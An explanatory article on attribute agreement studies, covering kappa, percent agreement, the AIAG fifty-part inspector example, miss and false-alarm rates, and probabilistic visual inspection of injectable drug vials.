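# Attribute agreement studies: how consistently inspectors judge the same parts

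## What an attribute agreement study measures

An attribute agreement study tests how consistently people sort things into categories. The organisers give several inspectors the same set of parts, have each inspector judge every part more than once without knowing they have seen it before, and count how often the verdicts match. In quality engineering, an attribute is a property recorded as a category, such as good or bad, rather than as a number on a scale. Manufacturers run these studies to find out whether they can rely on an inspection, and researchers in medicine and forensic science use much the same design. The person whose verdicts are being studied is called the appraiser, and one complete pass by an appraiser through the set of parts is called a trial.

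### Why verdicts need a method of their own

Testing a gauge that gives numbers is fairly straightforward, because the spread of repeated readings of one part can be measured. *Measurement Systems Analysis* (2010), the American car industry's reference manual from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), gives an example in which three appraisers measured ten parts three times each. Repeated readings of the same part by the same appraiser had a standard deviation of 0.200. Differences between the appraisers contributed a standard deviation of 0.227. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a combined measurement error of 0.302, compared with 1.042 for the real differences between the parts. Measurement error therefore made up about 8% of the total variance.

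An inspector who passes a casting on Monday and rejects it on Thursday has been inconsistent, but the inconsistency has no numerical size. AIAG therefore rules out the methods used for numerical measurements when a system sorts parts into categories. Gwet (2008), in *Intrarater Reliability*, gives two reasons why categories behave differently. A repeat judgment either matches the first or doesn't, with nothing in between, and an appraiser can choose the same category twice by chance, with a probability too large to ignore. So the study has to count matches and estimate how many would have occurred by chance.

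Counting agreements loses information that measurements keep. An inspector who sees a reading just inside the limit knows the next one may fall outside it, but a rating of "good" doesn't distinguish a perfect part from a barely acceptable one. For this reason, AIAG regards agreement counts as a second choice. Where a supplier has enough parts with measured values, the AIAG manual recommends plotting how often the gauge accepts a part against the part's true size, and it allows the counting methods only with the customer's consent.

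### Agreement with whom

Repeatability is how consistently an appraiser gives the same verdict when judging the same part again, and reproducibility is how consistently different appraisers agree on the same part. Neither measures whether the verdicts are correct. To measure that, the study needs a separate count of how often each appraiser matches a reference decision, which is the verdict the organisers treat as correct.

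An invented case with three parts shows how far these can come apart:

| Part | Reference decision | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Bad | Bad |
| 2 | Bad | Good | Good |
| 3 | Good | Bad | Bad |

This appraiser has perhaps misread the acceptance sheet. Repeatability is perfect, at three parts out of three, but agreement with the reference is zero. If the same appraiser had trained a colleague, the colleague might well give the same six verdicts, and reproducibility would be perfect too. According to *What is an attribute agreement analysis (also called attribute gage R&R study)?*, a help page for the statistics package Minitab, substantial agreement makes it possible that the ratings are accurate but does not guarantee it. But when two appraisers give opposite verdicts on a part, one of them is wrong.

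The International Organization for Standardization's *Selected illustrations of attribute agreement analysis* (2010) includes a worked example of a milder version. Three appraisers, Carol, Fiona and Kaka, judged the colour of 20 liquid crystal displays by eye, twice each. Each appraiser gave the same verdict both times on every display. Carol's verdicts also all matched the reference. Fiona twice passed display 5, which was bad, and Kaka twice rejected display 14, which was good.

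Fiona and Kaka thus have identical scores, 100% for repeatability and 95% against the reference, but their errors have different consequences. Fiona passed one of the five bad displays, which would have gone to a customer. Kaka scrapped one of the fifteen good ones. Quality engineers measure these errors separately, as the miss rate (the share of verdicts on bad parts that are passes) and the false-alarm rate (the share of verdicts on good parts that are rejections). A third look by Fiona would probably not have caught her error, since she had passed the display both times, but a second appraiser would have caught it.

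### How to set up a study

The organisers begin by choosing parts, and the authorities disagree on how to do this. ISO asks for more than 20 parts that represent the whole of production. In AIAG's example, the team deliberately takes about a quarter of its parts from near the lower limit of acceptability and another quarter from near the upper limit. It does so because nearly everyone passes a part in the middle of the range and nearly everyone rejects a gross defect, so a set made up of such parts would make any inspector look better than they are. Inspections go wrong on borderline parts, which are so close to a limit that verdicts on them vary.

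Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens (2015), in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, object to deliberately choosing hard cases when the study is to report kappa, the chance-corrected statistic described below. They count this among "misconceived sampling strategies" and want a random sample from the population that the inspectors will face. Suppose an inspector repeats the earlier verdict on 99% of clear parts and 70% of borderline ones. If borderline parts make up 4% of production, the inspector's repeatability on the line is 97.8%. In a study set that is half borderline, the same inspector's repeatability is 84.5%. A set heavy with borderline parts helps to find where verdicts are inconsistent, but it gives a poor estimate of how often they will be inconsistent in daily work, so a study that uses one should at least report the borderline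 parts separately.

The organisers should next settle the reference decision, without looking at the appraisers' verdicts. AIAG prefers an independent measurement on a better instrument, such as a coordinate measuring machine, which locates points on a part's surface. For properties that no instrument can measure, such as the look of a finish, experts decide beforehand which samples are good. This is a weaker basis because experts are appraisers too, and unless someone has tested their repeatability, the organisers are only assuming it.

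ISO recommends three to five appraisers and two or three trials each. Each extra trial takes time that could have gone to another part. Gwet simulated this trade-off for numerical scores, keeping the total number of scores fixed. When reliability was above 0.5, two to four repeats per subject gave the most precise estimates, and more than four tended to reduce precision. Something similar presumably holds for verdicts, which the simulation did not cover. The choice of appraisers also limits what the result applies to. The three in ISO's display study were chosen at random from a group with the same introductory training and similar experience, so a factory can learn little from their agreement about how a new recruit would do.

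The parts then need a random order, and AIAG describes a way to draw one from a hat. The organiser writes one slip for every pairing of an appraiser with a part (A1 for the first appraiser and the first part, B1 for the second appraiser and the same part), draws the slips one at a time, and follows that order. For the next trial, the organiser puts all the slips back and draws again. If the order stayed the same in every trial, fatigue at the end of a shift would affect the same parts each time, and an appraiser would always judge a doubtful part just after the same neighbour.

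Random order does little good if the appraiser recognises the parts. An appraiser who remembers rejecting the part with the scratched corner will reject it again, and the matching verdicts will count as repeatability even though they came from memory. The organisers therefore cover or change serial numbers, remove incidental marks where they can, and give the key to the parts' identities to someone who takes no part in the judging. Appraisers don't see their own earlier verdicts, their colleagues' verdicts or the reference decision. AIAG states the general aim as statistical independence, meaning that only the part itself should link one verdict with another.

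Re-presentation means giving an appraiser the same part again without saying so, and it should wait until the appraiser is unlikely to recognise the part. The right interval depends on the object. A tray of near-identical screws may be safe to bring back after an hour, while a memorable photograph could need months. If the object changes over time, as a patient or a sample of food does, a long wait may make a different verdict correct. The interval also matters when interpreting ISO's display study, in which three appraisers made 60 repeat judgements between them without changing a verdict. ISO describes random presentation but gives no interval between the trials. The displays may have been easy to judge, or the appraisers may have remembered some of them, since there were only 20.

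### Percent agreement

The simplest summary is percent agreement, the number of matches divided by the number of parts, times 100. OriginLab's *Algorithm for Attribute Agreement Analysis*, which documents a statistics program, counts a part as a match for an appraiser's repeatability only if all of that appraiser's trials gave the same verdict. For agreement between appraisers, every trial by every appraiser must match.

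This rule makes the percentage depend on the size of the study. Suppose all appraisers share the same usual verdict on each part, and each look independently has a 90% chance of producing that verdict and a 10% chance of producing the opposite one. With two trials, an appraiser's verdicts agree on 82% of parts (0.9² + 0.1²). With three trials, they agree on 73%, and with three appraisers doing three trials each, all nine verdicts agree on only 39%, even though the appraisers are just as consistent as before. Percent agreement in a two-trial study is a different quantity from percent agreement in a three-trial study, so comparing them directly is a mistake.

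### Kappa, and why it subtracts chance

A worse defect of percent agreement is that it can be high even when inspectors cannot tell good parts from bad. Harkins (2026), in *Cohen's Kappa*, gives the example of an inspector who calls every part good. In a batch that is 95% good, this inspector agrees with the reference on 95% of parts but detects no defects. Raters who use both categories can also agree by chance. The textbook chapter *Measurement in Health and Disease* calculates that if two raters independently call 80% of cases "appropriate", they will agree on 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A raw figure of 68% may therefore reflect some skill or none.

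Cohen's kappa takes this baseline away:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of verdicts that match, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share that would match by chance, given how often each appraiser uses each category. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most agreement possible beyond chance. For the inspector who passes everything, p<sub>e</sub> is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95, the same as p<sub>o</sub>, so kappa is zero.

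Harkins supplies a case small enough to work by hand. Two appraisers checked the same 35 parts:

| | Appraiser 2: good | Appraiser 2: not good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraiser 1: good | 21 | 6 | 27 |
| Appraiser 1: not good | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 24 | 11 | 35 |

They agreed on 21 + 5 = 26 parts, so p<sub>o</sub> = 26/35 = 0.743. The first appraiser called 27 of the 35 good and the second called 24 good, which makes chance agreement on "good" (27/35) × (24/35) = 0.529. Chance agreement on "not good" is (8/35) × (11/35) = 0.072. Together p<sub>e</sub> = 0.601, and

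κ = (0.743 − 0.601) / (1 − 0.601) = 0.356.

Harkins loosely describes the result as a "true agreement" of 35.6%, although the appraisers agreed on 26 parts. Chance would have produced about 21 agreements, so the appraisers agreed on about 5 more parts than expected by chance, out of a possible 14 more. That ratio, 5/14, is roughly 0.36, well below the 0.7 that ISO gives as the usual minimum.

The same calculation measures repeatability when one appraiser's two trials take the place of two appraisers. Gwet adapts data on a medical student who examined 100 patients twice for lung abnormalities and gave the same answer for 89 of them. Chance agreement is 0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.67, and kappa is also 0.67 (Gwet prints 0.673 because of a slip in the chance term). Of the 11 patients whose answers changed, ten went from "absent" to "present" and one went the other way. The student seems to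 have become more inclined to find abnormalities. Neither the 89% nor the kappa shows this, so it helps to look at the full table before reducing it to one number.

Kappa is 1 when every verdict matches, and it can fall below zero. In the three-part example, the appraiser's kappa against the reference is −0.8. Harkins treats negative values as a sign of a structural problem, such as a misunderstanding about what "good" means or an error in recording the data.

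Real inspectors do not guess in fixed proportions, and Erdmann and colleagues argue that "chance measurements" are hypothetical, with no definite behaviour to subtract. They prefer to interpret kappa as a measure of reliability, the fraction of all the variation in the verdicts that comes from real differences between the parts. Under that interpretation, kappa is the equivalent for verdicts of the 92% in the numerical gauge study above. Kappa therefore depends on prevalence, the share of truly bad parts in the set, as well as on the inspectors.

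### Where the method came from

Attribute agreement studies combine work on measuring instruments with work in psychology, where researchers had long needed to compare raters who sort people or answers into categories. On the instrument side, a gauge-study manual on 6sigma.us cites F. E. Grubbs's 1948 paper on estimating the precision of instruments and John Mandel's 1972 "Repeatability and Reproducibility." In psychology, the main statistic is kappa. Francis Galton used a similar statistic in his 1892 book *Finger Prints*, and Jacob Cohen introduced the modern version for two raters in 1960 (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, *Beyond kappa*, 1999). Joseph Fleiss published a version for many raters in 1971. ISO recommends Cohen's version when the study concerns particular appraisers and Fleiss's when the appraisers are drawn at random from a larger pool.

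Car manufacturers did much to make the method routine. AIAG published the first edition of its manual in 1990, with sponsorship from Chrysler, Ford and General Motors, and revised it in 1995, 2002 and 2010. The manual included kappa by the 2002 edition at the latest, judging from a summary of that edition by SPC for Excel, a publisher of quality-control software. ISO's report followed in December 2010. It lists the quality-management standard for car suppliers among the reasons for running a study, but only some of its five worked examples come from a factory. The others include sorting calls to a technical support centre, tasting bottled water and grading disability after a stroke.

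## The car-industry manual's example of fifty parts

AIAG's measurement manual works through an attribute study in which three appraisers each judge fifty parts three times. SigmaXL, a statistics add-in for Excel, uses the same data in a tutorial, and a newsletter from SPC for Excel (2010) uses the first thirty parts and renames the appraisers Bob, Tom and Sally. The manual prints every verdict and the measured size of every part, so anyone can redo the analysis. The appraisers look considerably worse part by part than in the summary statistics.

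The example comes from the fourth edition of June 2010, which is the most recent according to *Measurement Systems Analysis (MSA), Reference Manual Fourth Edition*, a listing in the American National Standards Institute's web store. A successor seems to be on the way. AIAG and VDA, the German car industry's association, published a joint manual on statistical process control in July 2026, according to AIAG's *International cooperation for higher quality* (2026). AIAG then advertised updates on joint manuals for both process control and measurement at its September 2026 quality summit.

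### The parts and the verdicts

In the example, a factory's process varies too much for its tolerance. Good parts measure between 0.45 and 0.55 (the manual gives no unit). The spread of the process, taken as six standard deviations, is twice as wide as that range, so about 13% of parts fall outside the limits. The factory has to sort every part until it fixes the process. It uses a go/no-go gauge, which shows whether to accept or reject a part but not its size, and the team wants to know how far to trust the sorting.

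AIAG generated the data for illustration and states that they came from "a measurement system with an actual %GRR = 25%", which means that six standard deviations of measurement error cover a quarter of the tolerance. Nobody running a real study knows the true figure in advance, but here it is known, so the methods can be checked against it.

Half the parts in the example are supposed to lie near a limit. AIAG also describes a "salted sample", in which the team starts with a random sample and adds parts from the zones where wrong decisions are possible. A good process makes few borderline parts, so a small random sample may contain none. The better the process, the larger a random sample has to be. AIAG says that a study needs "enough" parts. Erdmann and colleagues argue that kappa should come from a random sample, an objection that applies to salting.

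The printed data include fewer parts near the limits than the description suggests. Only ten of the fifty parts lie within 0.01 (a tenth of the tolerance) of a limit. But 16 of the fifty, or 32%, are bad according to the reference decisions, compared with 13% of the parts the process produces.

On 39 parts all nine verdicts agreed, with 28 accepted every time and 11 rejected every time. Every disagreement in the study, whether between appraisers, between trials or with the reference, falls on the other eleven:

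| Part | Size | Reference | Times A rejected it (of 3) | Times B rejected it | Times C rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.4497 | Bad | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 21 | 0.4523 | Good | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 | 0.4545 | Good | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 43 | 0.4624 | Good | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.4655 | Good | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 36 | 0.5431 | Good | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5450 | Good | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 22 | 0.5456 | Bad | 2 | 2 | 1 |
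| 26 | 0.5472 | Bad | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 0.5599 | Bad | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.5615 | Bad | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The reference column lists parts 22 and 26 as bad, although both measure less than the printed upper limit of 0.55. The column as a whole would fit an upper limit of about 0.545, so either the limit or these two decisions are probably a mistake. AIAG's own results all use the decisions as printed.

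### Kappa for each pair of appraisers

To compare two appraisers, AIAG matches their verdicts trial by trial, setting A's first verdict on a part against B's first verdict on it, and so on. Fifty parts and three trials make 150 comparisons for each pair. For A and B they come out like this:

| | B rejects | B accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rejects | 44 | 6 | 50 |
| A accepts | 3 | 97 | 100 |
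| Total | 47 | 103 | 150 |

A and B agreed on 44 + 97 = 141 comparisons, so p<sub>o</sub> = 0.940. A rejected on 50 of 150 looks and B on 47, which makes the chance of both rejecting (50/150) × (47/150) = 0.104. (The manual prints these two fractions the wrong way round, which does no harm to the product.) The chance of both accepting is (100/150) × (103/150) = 0.458. Together p<sub>e</sub> = 0.562, and

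κ = (0.940 − 0.562) / (1 − 0.562) = 0.86.

The same steps give 0.78 for A and C and 0.79 for B and C. The team then has the parts measured on a better instrument and treats the resulting reference decisions as a fourth appraiser's. Kappa against the reference is 0.88 for A, 0.92 for B and 0.77 for C. AIAG counts values above 0.75 as good to excellent and values below 0.40 as poor, so it concludes that the appraisers agree well with each other and with the reference.

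Most of this agreement comes from easy parts. The 39 parts on which nobody differed account for 117 of A and B's 141 agreements. On the eleven borderline parts, A and B agreed in only 24 of 33 comparisons, for a kappa of 0.46. B and C agreed in 19, for a kappa of 0.16. A and C agreed in 18, for a kappa of 0.09, which is hardly better than chance.

Choosing parts because the verdicts on them differed is bound to lower kappa. Choosing them by size alone is fairer. The ten parts within 0.01 of a limit give kappas of 0.53 for A and B, 0.27 for B and C, and 0.20 for A and C. These are a little higher than those for the parts chosen by disagreement, but still far below those for the full set.

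Comparing the verdicts on the eleven parts with the reference shows larger differences between the appraisers. B was wrong on 5 of 33 looks (15%), A on 8 (24%) and C on 15 (45%). C's error rate is close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin, yet C's kappa of 0.77 against the reference over all fifty parts still counts as good under the manual's rule. A gauge that reliably distinguishes 0.60 from 0.50 is of some use, but the factory's difficult decisions are about parts at 0.54 and 0.56.

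### Self-agreement over three trials

AIAG scores repeatability by counting the parts on which all three of an appraiser's verdicts matched. The last two columns below, recalculated from the printed verdicts, show the average agreement between two trials and the corresponding kappa.

| Appraiser | All three verdicts match | 95% confidence interval | Average for a pair of trials | Kappa between trials |
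|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 71–93% | 89% | 0.76 |
| B | 90% | 78–97% | 93% | 0.85 |
| C | 80% | 66–90% | 87% | 0.70 |

All nine verdicts matched on 39 of the fifty parts, or 78%, with a confidence interval of 64% to 89%. Scores against the reference are the same as these, because no appraiser gave the same wrong verdict three times. They would differ if part 26 were actually good, since B rejected it on every trial.

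The first column is lower than the third because it requires three matching verdicts. When appraiser A's verdicts on a part split two to one, one of the three pairs of trials still matches. A's verdicts split on eight parts, so the average agreement over pairs is (42 × 3 + 8 × 1) / 150, or 89%, compared with 84% when all three verdicts must match. For this reason, SigmaXL warns against treating the percentage as an absolute measure and recommends kappa for judging whether an appraiser is consistent enough.

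The average also hides a difference between the trials. A's first two trials agree on 48 of the fifty parts, or 96%, and the last two on only 42. If the team had stopped after two trials, A would have looked like a very consistent inspector. Sorting the errors by trial gives the same impression for the whole group:

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's errors | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| B's errors | 0 | 2 | 3 |
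| C's errors | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 2 | 11 | 15 |

If the 28 errors had fallen at random across the three trials, the first trial would have had two or fewer errors in about one study in 800. With real inspectors, a quality engineer would want to know whether they were tired by the third trial or whether the gauge had worn or drifted. In generated data, the pattern may be an accident or a result of how someone built the example. AIAG's tables pool the trials, so a team that copied their layout would not see such a pattern in its own data.

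The confidence intervals are also wide. A's interval of 71% to 93% covers every grade on the manual's scale, from unacceptable to acceptable. AIAG observes that each appraiser's score falls inside the others' intervals, concludes that the team cannot reject the hypothesis of equal effectiveness, and takes this as reinforcing the kappa results. This is weak support, because a study of fifty parts would miss quite large differences. Comparing appraisers on the same parts works slightly better. C wavered on six parts where B was steady, and the reverse happened on one. But a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would still occur by chance about one time in eight.

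### Misses and false alarms

For a factory that is sorting out bad parts, the direction of an error matters more than overall agreement. AIAG offers guidelines for three measures, shown here with the appraisers' results:

| | Acceptable | Marginal | Unacceptable | A's result | B's result | C's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 90% or more | 80% or more | Below 80% | 84% | 90% | 80% |
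| Miss rate | 2% or less | 5% or less | Above 5% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% or less | 10% or less | Above 10% | 4.9% | 2.0% | 8.8% |

The study has 16 bad parts, so each appraiser had 48 chances to miss one. A and B each passed a bad part three times, and C did so six times. All three miss rates are unacceptable under the manual's guideline, including B's, even though B has a kappa of 0.92 against the reference. AIAG does not draw attention to this. It notes that no appraiser was acceptable on all three measures and none was unacceptable on all three. It then asks whether the appraisers need training, whether the guidelines should change and whether the customer accepts the risks.

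Kappa can be high even when the miss rate fails, because it counts misses and false alarms as the same kind of disagreement and correct verdicts on easy parts offset both. B was right on 145 of 150 looks. Three of the five errors were misses, and the miss rate divides those by only the 48 looks at defective parts.

The study is too small to test the 2% guideline properly. One miss in 48 looks is a 2.1% miss rate, so an appraiser has to catch the bad parts every time to count as acceptable. Someone with a true miss rate of 2% would fail about 62% of the time if each look were independent. In practice the looks are not independent, because misses cluster on the borderline parts. The 11 clearly bad parts produced no misses in 99 looks. On the five borderline bad parts, A and B each missed 3 times in 15 and C missed 6. A team could therefore lower every miss rate in the study by replacing a few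 of those five with gross defects.

The doubtful reference decisions have a large effect too. If parts 22 and 26 are actually good, as their sizes and the printed limits imply, the miss rates fall to 2.4% for A, 4.8% for B and 7.1% for C, and only C's is unacceptable. The false-alarm rates rise to 8.3%, 6.5% and 11.1%, since the appraisers mostly rejected these two parts. Two parts out of fifty therefore determine whether the inspectors' main fault is passing bad parts or rejecting good ones. Errors still increase across the trials if both parts are counted as good, from 6 to 11 to 17.

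The AIAG manual defines effectiveness as the number of correct decisions divided by the number of opportunities for a decision, but its table counts a part as correct only if all three of the appraiser's decisions on it were right. Under the written definition, the scores are 94.7% for A, 96.7% for B and 90.0% for C. All three appraisers then reach the acceptable grade, whereas only B does in the manual's table. SigmaXL reports both quantities, calling the count by part "agreement" and the count by decision "effectiveness".

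### What a rejection means once the process improves

Miss and false-alarm rates give the chance of each verdict on a part known to be good or bad. A production manager with a bin of rejected parts wants to know instead how many of them are really bad. AIAG says people commonly confuse these two questions, and it illustrates the difference with appraiser B, who rejected 93.8% of bad parts and 2.0% of good ones.

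Suppose the factory improves its process until the natural spread just fits the tolerance. About 0.27% of parts are then bad. Out of 100,000 parts, 270 are bad and B rejects about 253 of them. The other 99,730 are good, but B rejects 2% of those as well, which is about 1,995. The bin holds 2,248 parts, of which 253 are bad, or 11%. As a formula, this is Bayes' theorem:

Pr(bad | rejected) = (0.938 × 0.0027) / (0.938 × 0.0027 + 0.020 × 0.9973) = 0.11.

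In the study itself, 45 of B's 47 rejections were correct. The low figure comes from the rarity of bad parts. When few parts are bad, even a small false-alarm rate can mean that most rejected parts are good.

The 11% is doubtful, however, because the calculation keeps B's error rates fixed while the process changes. Both of B's false alarms were on borderline parts, and an improved process makes far fewer of those. AIAG makes the same point about the study's results in general. It expects that if the process improved further, until the tolerance was a third wider than the natural spread, there would be no parts in the doubtful zones and no wrong decisions, so all three appraisers would pass even though neither they nor the gauge had changed.

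The measurement error stated in the manual allows a better estimate. If part sizes and measurement errors both follow normal curves, with the process spread equal to the tolerance and the error spread a quarter of it, the false-alarm rate drops to about 0.15%, because nearly all good parts are well away from the limits. The miss rate rises to about 22%, because most bad parts are only just outside the limits. About 59% of the rejected parts are really bad, so the rejection bin would be much less wasteful than in the manual's example.

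### The width of the doubtful zone

AIAG considers it a weakness that the counting methods ignore the measured sizes, and it offers a simple method that uses them, called signal detection. The team sorts the parts by size and finds the ranges where the appraisers disagreed. Near the upper limit, everyone accepted the part at 0.542704 and everyone rejected the part at 0.566152, with disputed parts in between, so the zone is 0.0234 wide. The zone near the lower limit runs from 0.446697 to 0.470832 and is 0.0241 wide. The average width, 0.0238, estimates six standard deviations of measurement error. This is 24% of the tolerance of 0.100, close to the 25% used to generate the data.

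The closeness is partly luck, because the edges of each zone depend on which sizes happened to be in the sample. The disputed parts themselves cover only 0.0158 near the lower limit and 0.0184 near the upper one, or about 17% of the tolerance on average. With more parts near the limits, the edges could have fallen anywhere between the two estimates. Further trials could also widen the zones by revealing rarer errors on parts that now look clear. AIAG notes in a footnote that the quality of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and on how well it represents the process.

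Even so, the width is in some ways more useful than kappa. Adding fifty perfect parts to the study would not change the width or the miss rate, but it would cut the false-alarm rate by roughly half or more. The factory can also use the width to see which sizes need a second look. However, someone has to measure every part on a better instrument. Where that is impossible, AIAG allows the team to rank the parts and use expert knowledge to judge the widths.

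A more thorough version uses fewer parts and many more trials of each. AIAG asks for at least eight parts of known size, each put through the gauge twenty times, and plots how often the gauge accepts each one. In its example, the lower limit is −0.010. The gauge accepted a part of size −0.012 in 8 of 20 trials and one of size −0.011 in 16 of 20, although both were too small. The fitted curve crosses 50% at about −0.0123, so the gauge's working limit is about 0.0023 too low. The fifty-part study cannot locate an appraiser's working limit nearly as precisely, because each appraiser judges each part only three times.

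### Where the thresholds come from

"There are no theory-based decision criteria on acceptable risk," AIAG writes, and it describes its acceptance guidelines as heuristics based on individual "beliefs" about what will pass. It says the final criteria should reflect how a wrong decision would affect later stages of production and the customer, which it considers a judgment for people who know the product, not for statisticians. The same 2% limit on missed defects would hardly suit both cracks in a brake part and scratches on a bracket.

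*New MSA Manual 4th Edition June 2010*, a release notice posted by JQuality (2010), describes the manual as recommended guidance, so its guidelines are not formal requirements either. However, suppliers need their customer's approval for methods that the manual does not cover, according to Document Center's sales listing, *Measurement Systems Analysis (MSA)*.

Software often applies stricter cut-offs. SigmaXL colours kappa green from 0.90, yellow from 0.70, which is also ISO's usual minimum, and red below that. All three pairs of appraisers are yellow, though the manual's rule rates them good. Against the reference, B is green at 0.92, while A and C are yellow. For effectiveness, SigmaXL sets its boundaries at 95% and 85% of individual decisions. These boundaries assume equal numbers of good and bad parts, which this study does not have. SigmaXL rates the measurement system as marginal and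 in need of improvement, whereas the manual concluded from the kappas that agreement was good because its cut-off for good agreement is lower.

The choice of parts can do the same. The first thirty parts, which SPC for Excel analyses, include eight of the eleven borderline ones. C's kappa against the reference is 0.77 on all fifty parts but 0.72 on those thirty, below the manual's 0.75 line. C's effectiveness drops from a marginal 80% to an unacceptable 76.7%, and the false-alarm rate rises from a marginal 8.8% to an unacceptable 11.1%. The inspectors' verdicts on those thirty parts are the same in both analyses. The difference comes from the other twenty parts, of which only three are borderline. C judged the remaining seventeen correctly every time.

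## Drug vials inspected dozens of times

Three inspections are too few to tell whether inspectors reject a part half the time or nearly always. Makers of injectable drugs need to know the difference, so when they test a new inspection machine, they usually have people inspect the same vial up to fifty times. The makers then estimate each vial's rejection probability, which is the chance that an inspector rejects it in any one inspection. Percent agreement can be calculated from this probability with simple arithmetic.

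### Why the same vial passes and fails

Official drug standards require injections to be essentially free of visible particles, such as specks of glass, rubber or fibre, so manufacturers inspect every container. In manual inspection, a person gently swirls the vial and looks at it for about five seconds against a white background and five against a black one. Whether the person sees a particle depends partly on which way the particle is facing.

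A particle's size has the most effect on whether inspectors detect it. Narhi, Bou-Assaf and colleagues (2021), in *Filling the Pharmacopeial Gaps of Visual Inspection*, summarise studies in which researchers put plastic beads of known size into containers. Inspectors detected beads smaller than 50 micrometres less than 5% of the time. The detection rate rose to 70% for sizes between 50 and 100 micrometres and exceeded 95% for most particles above 200 micrometres. Fibres can be harder to see than beads, and so can clumps of protein, which bend light much as the surrounding liquid does. Fedorowicz, Zerr and colleagues (2025), in *Definition of Particle Visibility Threshold in Parenteral Drug Products*, found that particles of different shapes had the same visibility threshold when compared by area instead of length, though the threshold still varied with the container and the fill volume.

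Knapp and Kushner, who both worked at the drug company Schering, concluded in *Generalized Methodology For Evaluation of Parenteral Inspection Procedures* (1980) that inspection by people or machines is "probabilistic rather than deterministic". Knapp (1999) reports in *The Scientific Basis for Visible Particle Inspection* that Schering had built a semi-automated system to clear a backlog of a life-saving antibiotic, and had to prove that the system rejected serious defects as reliably as skilled inspectors did. People in the trade already spoke loosely of good, grey and bad containers, and Knapp and Kushner gave the three categories numerical limits.

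Knapp also recalls a 1940 court case in which Bristol Labs challenged the US Food and Drug Administration's finding that its ampoules contained visible particles. On the witness stand, the experienced inspector who had reported the contamination could not tell the contaminated ampoules from good ones, and the court dismissed the case. The inspector's original verdicts may still have been reasonable. If the particles were near the limit of visibility, a second look would often have given a different result.

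The idea is now official guidance in the United States, where the drug-standards body USP describes visual inspection as "a probabilistic process" in *〈1790〉 Visual Inspection of Injections*.

### Fifty verdicts on each vial

La Vague's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023), an article in the magazine of the pharmaceutical association A3P, describes how the method worked at a LEO Pharma plant in Vernouillet, France. The plant was installing an automated inspection machine and had to show that the machine detected known defects at least as well as people.

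The team put together a test kit in which 10% of the units contained a particle and 90% were good. The particles were of kinds known from production (glass, stainless steel, piston seal, plastics and fibres) in several sizes. Five inspectors each went through the whole kit ten times and recorded a verdict on every unit, which gave 50 verdicts per unit. The share of those verdicts that were rejections is the estimate of the unit's rejection probability, and it decides the unit's zone:

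| Zone | Share of looks that rejected the unit |
|---|---|
| Accept | Below 30% |
| Grey | 30% to just under 70% |
| Reject | 70% or more |

The inspectors' score is the reject-zone efficiency, the average rejection rate of the units in the reject zone. Suppose inspectors check each vial 50 times and reject three of the vials 50, 45 and 37 times. The rates are 100%, 90% and 74%, so the reject-zone efficiency is 88%. A fourth vial with 34 rejections (68%) falls in the grey zone and isn't included in the average.

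The machine then inspects the same kit repeatedly. Its score is its average rejection rate on the vials that people placed in the reject zone, and it passes if its score is at least as high as theirs. Rejecting the fourth vial every time does not raise its score. If it rejects the third only 40% of the time, that 40% goes into its average.

La Vague labels its data as illustrative, so its worked figure of 88% for manual inspection does not measure how well the plant's inspectors performed, and the article gives no real score for the machine either. It does report that the product contained harmless air bubbles, and that the team wanted to confirm that the machine was rejecting vials because of the particles. This required reviewing about 4,000 image sequences from 50 runs and several cameras. The check mattered because bubbles can inflate the score. If a machine detects the particle in 85%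 of looks and independently mistakes a bubble for a particle in 20%, it rejects the vial 88% of the time (1 − 0.15 × 0.80).

To reduce the work, the team used tables from Knapp's later work with Lee Abramson. (A related paper, Knapp and Abramson (1990), extended the original method to other imported machines.) The tables give a constant that depends on the two expected efficiencies, and dividing it by the number of reject-zone units gives the number of runs. For efficiencies of 88%, the constant is 914, so 80 units need 12 runs (914/80 = 11.4, rounded up) and 30 units need 31. For efficiencies of 75%, 80 units need 21 runs. La Vague leaves the mathematics to a handbook, but 914 matches the number of looks at which the difference between two rates of 88% has a one-sided 95% margin of error of 2.5 percentage points.

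La Vague recommends the tables for manual inspection too, where the savings would be larger. A kit with 80 reject-zone vials and nine good vials for every defective one holds at least 800 vials. At ten seconds per vial, 50 passes take about 111 hours and 12 passes take about 27.

But the same manual looks both choose the vials and set the standard for the machine, which biases the comparison when there are few looks. A vial that inspectors would reject half the time in the long run has a 17% chance of being rejected in at least 70% of ten looks, but only about a 1 in 300 chance with 50 looks. Vials that enter the reject zone by luck have manual scores above their true rejection rates, while the machine's scores for them aren't inflated. If the kit's rejection probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which Knapp considers ideal, the inspectors' reject-zone efficiency averages 85%. A machine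 with the same rejection probabilities would average about 84% if the inspectors had made 50 looks, but only 79% if they had made ten. A plant can avoid this bias by choosing the vials with one set of looks and measuring the inspectors' efficiency with another.

Even without the bias, a machine exactly as good as the inspectors would score lower than they did about half the time. In *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use*, a guide from the ECA Foundation, Posset, Krumbein and colleagues (2025) ask for at least ten inspections each by machine and by people, with "statistically equivalent" results. They compare detection rates by type of defect and do not require a comparison for each container.

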